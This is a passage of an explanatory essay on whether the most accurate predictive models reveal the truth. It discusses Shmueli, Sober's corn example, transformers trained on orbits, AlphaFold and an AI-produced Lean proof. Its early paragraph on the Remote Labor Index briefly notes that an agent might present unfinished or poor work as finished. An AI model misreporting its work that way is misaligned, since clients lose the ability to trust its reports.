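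These are much better targets than passing a fixed set of tests, but people still have to decide what good work is. Lu and colleagues call the design of grading criteria "inherently subjective". A maintainer has to decide which faults are blockers and how much each of the others matters, and another maintainer might decide differently. A language model then judges the code against some of the quality criteria, so someone also has to check that its judgements match the maintainer's.

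Past decisions can't fully replace this judgement. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle errors in the merged code. If the benchmark had used the projects' decisions as its label, it would have repeated those errors, much as the health software repeated existing inequalities in spending.

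A client reading the Remote Labor Index faces a different decision, which is whether to hire an agent. A success rate of 41.3% means nearly six projects in ten fall short of a professional's work. Some of those may be obviously useless and others almost good enough, and an agent might present both as finished. The decision depends on how much harm a failure would do and how easily the client can spot one. A client who can't tell good results from bad ones will need a professional to check them all.

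## Whether the best predictor is closest to the truth

A test set drawn from the right source and labeled with the right outcome can show which model predicts best. The best predictor is sometimes an equation that the analyst knows to be false, which counts against Breiman's expectation that the most accurate model would also give the most reliable information about nature.

### Leaving out a real cause

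Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the conditions under which dropping a real cause improves predictions. Suppose the output depends on two causes:

$$y=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\text{noise}$$

An analyst can estimate both coefficients from *n* cases, or leave out *x*₂ and estimate only β₁. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the noise has variance σ². Estimating β₂ then adds about σ²/*n* to the expected squared error, because the estimate misses the true value by roughly that much (squared) on average. Leaving out *x*₂ avoids this, but every prediction then lacks the term β₂*x*₂, which adds β₂². The false equation therefore predicts better when

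$$|\beta_2|<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

With 50 cases and σ = 2, the limit is about 0.28.

| True effect of *x*₂ | Error added by estimating it | Error added by leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The limit is also the standard error of the estimate, so adding an input improves the predictions only if its effect is larger than the typical error in estimating it. Under Shmueli's general condition, the shorter equation is more likely to predict better when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak or the inputs are highly correlated. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.65, because *x*₁ already accounts for most of the variation in *x*₂.

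For a true effect of 0.2, dropping *x*₂ lowers the total expected error by only about 1%, since most of the error is noise. But if *x*₂ is the dose of a drug, a reader could wrongly conclude from the resulting equation that the drug does nothing. A researcher using Akaike's criterion, which estimates predictive error, would drop *x*₂ about three times in four.

This conflict shrinks with more data. With 5,000 cases, the limit falls to 0.028, and the true equation predicts better unless the effect is tiny. So the best predictor depends on sample size, even though the causes of the output stay the same.

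Another conflict remains however large the sample is. Shmueli describes economists who used 461 eBay coin auctions to study how features such as the opening bid and the seller's ratings affect the final price. The number of bidders probably affects the price too, but they left it out because it depends on the bidders' own choices. For example, a low opening bid may attract more bidders, and an equation that held their number fixed would miss this part of the opening bid's effect. But someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction should use the number of bids so far, since it is known by then and helps the forecast.

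Equally accurate equations can also use different inputs. In *Machine Learning* (2017), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess predicted the values of American houses with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They divided their data at random into ten parts and fitted the lasso to each. The ten equations predicted about equally well, but a variable that one equation used was often missing from another. Houses with more rooms usually have more floor area, so either variable can replace the other in a prediction. Someone deciding whether to add a room can't tell from such an equation how much the room itself is worth.

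Shmueli still thinks that scientists who want explanations should test predictions more often. She cites a search of 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals, which found 52 empirical articles with predictive claims and only seven that built or tested predictive models properly. An accurate black box can show how predictable something is. If a theory predicts much worse than the black box, it has probably missed something, even though the black box doesn't show what.

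### Whether finite data rule out realism

Instrumentalists judge a theory by how well it predicts, while realists want it to be true. In June 2012, at a workshop on Ockham's razor at Carnegie Mellon University, the engineer Vladimir Cherkassky joined Vapnik in arguing that learning theory supports instrumentalism. He restated the case afterwards in *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, writing that nobody can estimate a true model from finite data but that it is possible to estimate a good predictive one. He concluded that realism is impossible and that instrumentalism "follows directly from a sound scientific theory".

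The argument relies on Vapnik's distinction between identifying a function and imitating it, but it compares the two unfairly. The guarantee for imitation requires assumptions, namely that the cases are independent draws from one source and that the class of functions has a finite VC dimension. Cherkassky grants these assumptions to the predictor and grants the realist nothing similar. If the realist may assume that the true function is a linear equation, finite data can limit the distance from the truth as well. For squared loss and inputs with a mean of zero,

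$$R(\alpha)-R(\alpha_0)=(\alpha-\alpha_0)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\alpha-\alpha_0)\ \ge\ \lambda\,\lVert\alpha-\alpha_0\rVert^2$$

where α₀ stands for the true coefficients, α for the estimated ones and *R* for expected error. Σ is the table of the inputs' variances and covariances, and λ is its smallest eigenvalue. For inputs with a variance of 1, λ is 1 if they are uncorrelated and close to 0 if two of them are nearly copies of each other.

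Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the standardized inputs. If λ is 1, an equation whose expected squared error is within 0.01 of the lowest possible has coefficients within 0.1 of the true ones. If there are two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, λ is 0.01, and an equation with the same excess error can have coefficients as far as 1 from the true ones. Finding the true coefficients is therefore much harder than predicting well for some data and no harder for others.

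A defender of Vapnik could fairly object that nobody knows whether the true function is linear. But past cases alone also cannot establish that future cases will come from the same source.

The inference has another gap, because scientists may be able to collect a better data set when the one they have can't identify the truth. Much of experimental science consists of changing the source of the data, which learning theory takes as given. For example, an experimenter who sets *x*₂ at random, independently of *x*₁, raises λ from 0.01 to 1.

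The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo attended the workshop and objected on her blog. In *Deviates, Sloths, and Exiles*, Mayo (2012) asks why we must choose between a single true theory and bare prediction. She argues that machine learning is a small part of science, so a philosophy that suits it may not suit the rest. She also asks how its practitioners know that understanding mechanisms wouldn't improve their predictions. *Ockham Workshop, Day 3* (2012) summarizes her alternative, which is to probe theories in ways that could expose their faults and rule out their rivals.

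Cherkassky took Mayo to be promising methods that learn from arbitrarily changing sources, and wrote that he knew of none. She denied claiming this, and asked where the background knowledge needed to set up a learning problem comes from. For instance, someone has to judge whether the cases are independent. She doubts that all such knowledge reduces to further prediction problems. Cherkassky did not answer this in his reply, but he limited his claim to models estimated from data and set aside knowledge from first principles. With that limit, his advice is sound for an analyst who has only a table of records, but it doesn't show that science in general has to be instrumentalist.

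In the discussion under Cherkassky's reply, the statistician Christian Hennig gave cluster analysis, which looks for groups in unlabelled data, as an example of research for which prediction is the wrong test. Researchers often test a clustering method on data with known labels, such as patients with and without a tumour, and count how many patients it assigns to the right group. But the same patients may differ even more clearly in some condition that nobody recorded. A method that grouped them by that condition would score poorly, even though the grouping would be a discovery.

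### Corn plants and the aim of science

In a 1994 article, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's criterion to defend a milder instrumentalism. They explained the value of simplicity without assuming that nature is simple. Simpler models overfit less, and Akaike's penalty estimates how much less.

Sober (1999), in *Instrumentalism Revisited*, rejects the older doctrine that theories are neither true nor false. He defines instrumentalism as the view that predictive accuracy is the only ultimate goal in evaluating theories, so simplicity matters only as a means to it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had called the dispute between instrumentalism and realism merely verbal, arguing that both recommend the same choices in practice. To test this claim, Sober looked for a case where scientists must choose between truth and predictive accuracy.

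He imagines comparing the average heights of plants in two fields of corn. One hypothesis is that the averages are equal, and the other is that they differ by some amount. The first is almost certainly false, since two large fields won't have the same average to a thousand decimal places. Yet scientists don't reject it when they find only a small difference between their samples.

Suppose heights within each field have a standard deviation of five inches, and the fields' true average heights differ by one inch. An analyst can estimate each field's average separately, or assume the averages are equal and pool the samples. The table gives the expected squared distance between the estimate and a field's true average.

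| Plants sampled in each field | Separate averages | One pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

With ten plants per field, the false hypothesis gives better predictions of new samples, because pooling doubles the number of plants behind each estimate. Akaike's criterion can detect this from the data. If the two samples average 60 and 62 inches, allowing the fields to differ raises the log-likelihood by only 0.4 with ten plants per field, less than the 1 that the criterion requires for an extra parameter. With 1,000 plants per field, the same difference would raise it by 40. (Sober uses the same averages with a variance of one, but a two-inch difference would then be highly significant even with ten plants per field.)

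The true averages would predict best, so Nagel was right about specific hypotheses without adjustable parameters. Sober uses a story about buses to explain why trying to find the truth can still be a poor way to predict. One of the buses numbered 1 to 10 stops at your friend's door, but you don't know which, and the other nine go far away. The buses numbered 11 to 20 all stop nearby. If you want to get close, a high-numbered bus is the better choice, although you know it won't reach the door.

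Sober infers that scientists who keep the hypothesis of equal averages are aiming at predictive accuracy. He considers the reply that they only mean "approximately equal". If that meant within two inches, they should keep the hypothesis when a large sample shows a difference of one inch, but they reject it.

A better realist reply is that the scientists want to know which field has the taller plants. They suspend judgement because they care about the truth and ten plants per field may be too few to tell. The table also measures closeness to the truth. With ten plants per field, the pooled estimate is on average closer to each field's true mean height, so a realist who wants to be approximately right would choose it too. Sober concedes the point about closeness but replies that the scientists still decline to reject a hypothesis they know to be false.

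Sober concludes that a scientist can accept that the averages differ and still accept that assuming they are equal will predict better. In *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism* (2023), he holds that truth and accuracy are both legitimate goals, and that the same scientist may pursue truth in one problem and accuracy in another.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, object that predictive arguments for simplicity don't explain how it helps anyone find true theories. Their theorem is that scientists who prefer simple theories retract their opinions less often on the way to the truth. Suppose the true curve bends slightly. Someone who starts with a straight line has to change once, when there are enough data to reveal the bend. Someone who starts with a more complicated curve may have to switch to the line and then abandon that too. According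 to the blog post *Ockham Workshop, Day 2* (2012), this defence of simplicity works even if the truth is complex.

### Predictive success as evidence of truth

Realists often cite Hilary Putnam's 1975 argument that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Sober replies that a record of accurate predictions is much more probable if a theory is true than if it is false, but just as probable if the theory is predictively accurate, whether or not it is true. The record therefore gives no reason to think the theory is true rather than just predictively accurate.

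Bode's law is a case of success without truth. In the eighteenth century, the astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode noticed that the distances of the planets from the Sun roughly follow the formula

$$\text{distance}=0.4+0.3\times2^k$$

in units of the Earth's distance, with *k* = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. As *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* recounts, the discovery of Uranus soon afterwards seemed to confirm it. The formula gives 19.6 for Uranus, and the true distance is 19.2. But for the next planet, Neptune, it gives 38.8, and the true distance is 30.1. Astronomers had found Neptune by applying Newton's law of gravitation to irregularities in the motion of Uranus.

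Sober is right that predictions of one kind can't distinguish a true theory from a merely accurate one, but predictions of a different kind sometimes can, because there is no reason to expect a theory that is wrong about the mechanism to stay accurate when conditions change. Newton's law passed many more such tests than Bode's, although physicists later found that it too is only approximately true.

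### A neural network trained on orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

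They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. The network had 109 million parameters. On held-out systems its *R*² was above 0.9999, and it could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn a new Newtonian quantity. They therefore trained the network further on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that averages the two most similar known cases did well with equally few examples when given the true masses, positions and velocities.

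They then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for short formulas that described the network's predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a model that had the true state.

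In these simulations a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network had little chance to learn about mass from positions, which made part of the test harder. Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by including two force values from each test system in the further training, but the resulting laws were still wrong.

They found something similar in networks trained on records of Othello games. When a network had to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had been trained only to predict moves, and it had learned enough about the board to do that.

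### Two replies

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit as the network encoded it, the circle broke up into four clouds of points. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't compute a force that depends on them.

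They trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. To find out what each network computed, they fitted linear equations that predict a physical quantity from the network's internal activity. The table gives the approximate *R*² of these equations.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
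|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The result for two positions makes sense, because for a short time step Δ*t*

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf a_t$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network has to compute the acceleration to get the rest. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did.

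The networks that could use more positions predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. The best predictor in this experiment was therefore further from Newton's law than a worse one. It was still true of the data, since every simulated orbit was an ellipse, but Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses is much less general than Newton's law. Three stars of similar mass, for example, don't usually move in ellipses around each other. Liu suggests in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that training on more varied motion would favour Newton's law, but reports no experiment on this.

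In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is at fault, because training the network further changes it and may destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear equation to predict the force from its internal activity. Under conditions outside the training range, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training like that of Vafa and colleagues, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. That training used stars of a single mass and made speed and distance harder to recover from the network's activity.

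The opposite error is also possible. Another network had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops, and a linear equation recovered almost nothing about the energy from the network's activity. After further training, the network predicted the energy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, because that training had taught it the task.

Internò and colleagues also found some support for Breiman's hope. In a simulated layer of turbulent gas, the network with the lowest prediction error also had the activity that best revealed the gas's energy. A formula search on that network's results gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. For the orbits, the search found a formula with a 1/*r*² term but also an unexplained remainder. The linear equation's force predictions were still wrong by about 25% on average.

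Neither reply fully answers Vafa and colleagues. They had already pointed out that many quantities may be recoverable from a network's activity, and that recovering one doesn't show that the network uses it. An experimenter could test whether the network uses the force by altering the activity that encodes it and checking whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly. Both sides could also be right if the network encodes something close to the force but doesn't use it when learning a new task from a few examples. The *R*² of 0.9999 can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures only how accurately the network predicts positions.

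### Proteins and proofs

Scientists already use predictive networks they can't interpret. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* mentions uses in protein folding and the search for new drugs, and quotes Vafa's view that such models have "a long way to go" even in basic mechanics.

Protein structure prediction shows how much a good predictor can contribute even if it doesn't simulate the underlying process. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict newly measured structures that the organizers hold back. For most of the proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 uses the protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms, and doesn't simulate folding.

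A structure predicted by AlphaFold is a claim about a molecule that experimenters can check. A biologist can use it to learn something true about where a drug might attach without understanding the network, but will learn much less about how the protein chain folds, because the contest scores only the final shape. High accuracy is good evidence for the kind of claim tested, and weaker evidence for claims about the process behind it.

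Mathematics requires proof, which is a stricter standard than a test score. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the colouring puzzle that Pitt and Valiant used. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

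The proof of the conjecture came with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Like a test set, Lean's check does not depend on how a system arrived at its answer. But a model that is right on 99.99% of its test cases can still fail on the next one, or on cases from another source, while a proved theorem holds for every case it covers. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture.

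A proof can also give people an explanation that a prediction lacks. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Other mathematicians can study that construction and use it elsewhere, even if nobody can interpret the network that produced it. A model that nobody can interpret can still produce knowledge that people can understand, which neither Breiman's forests nor the orbit network did on their own. The proof doesn't show whether the network has anything like a mathematician's understanding, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on that.

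Checked proofs can't replace test data in the sciences, because a proof only shows what follows from its premises. The proof checker Lean can confirm that an inverse-square force produces elliptical orbits, but astronomers have to observe the planets to find out whether the force on them is inverse-square.
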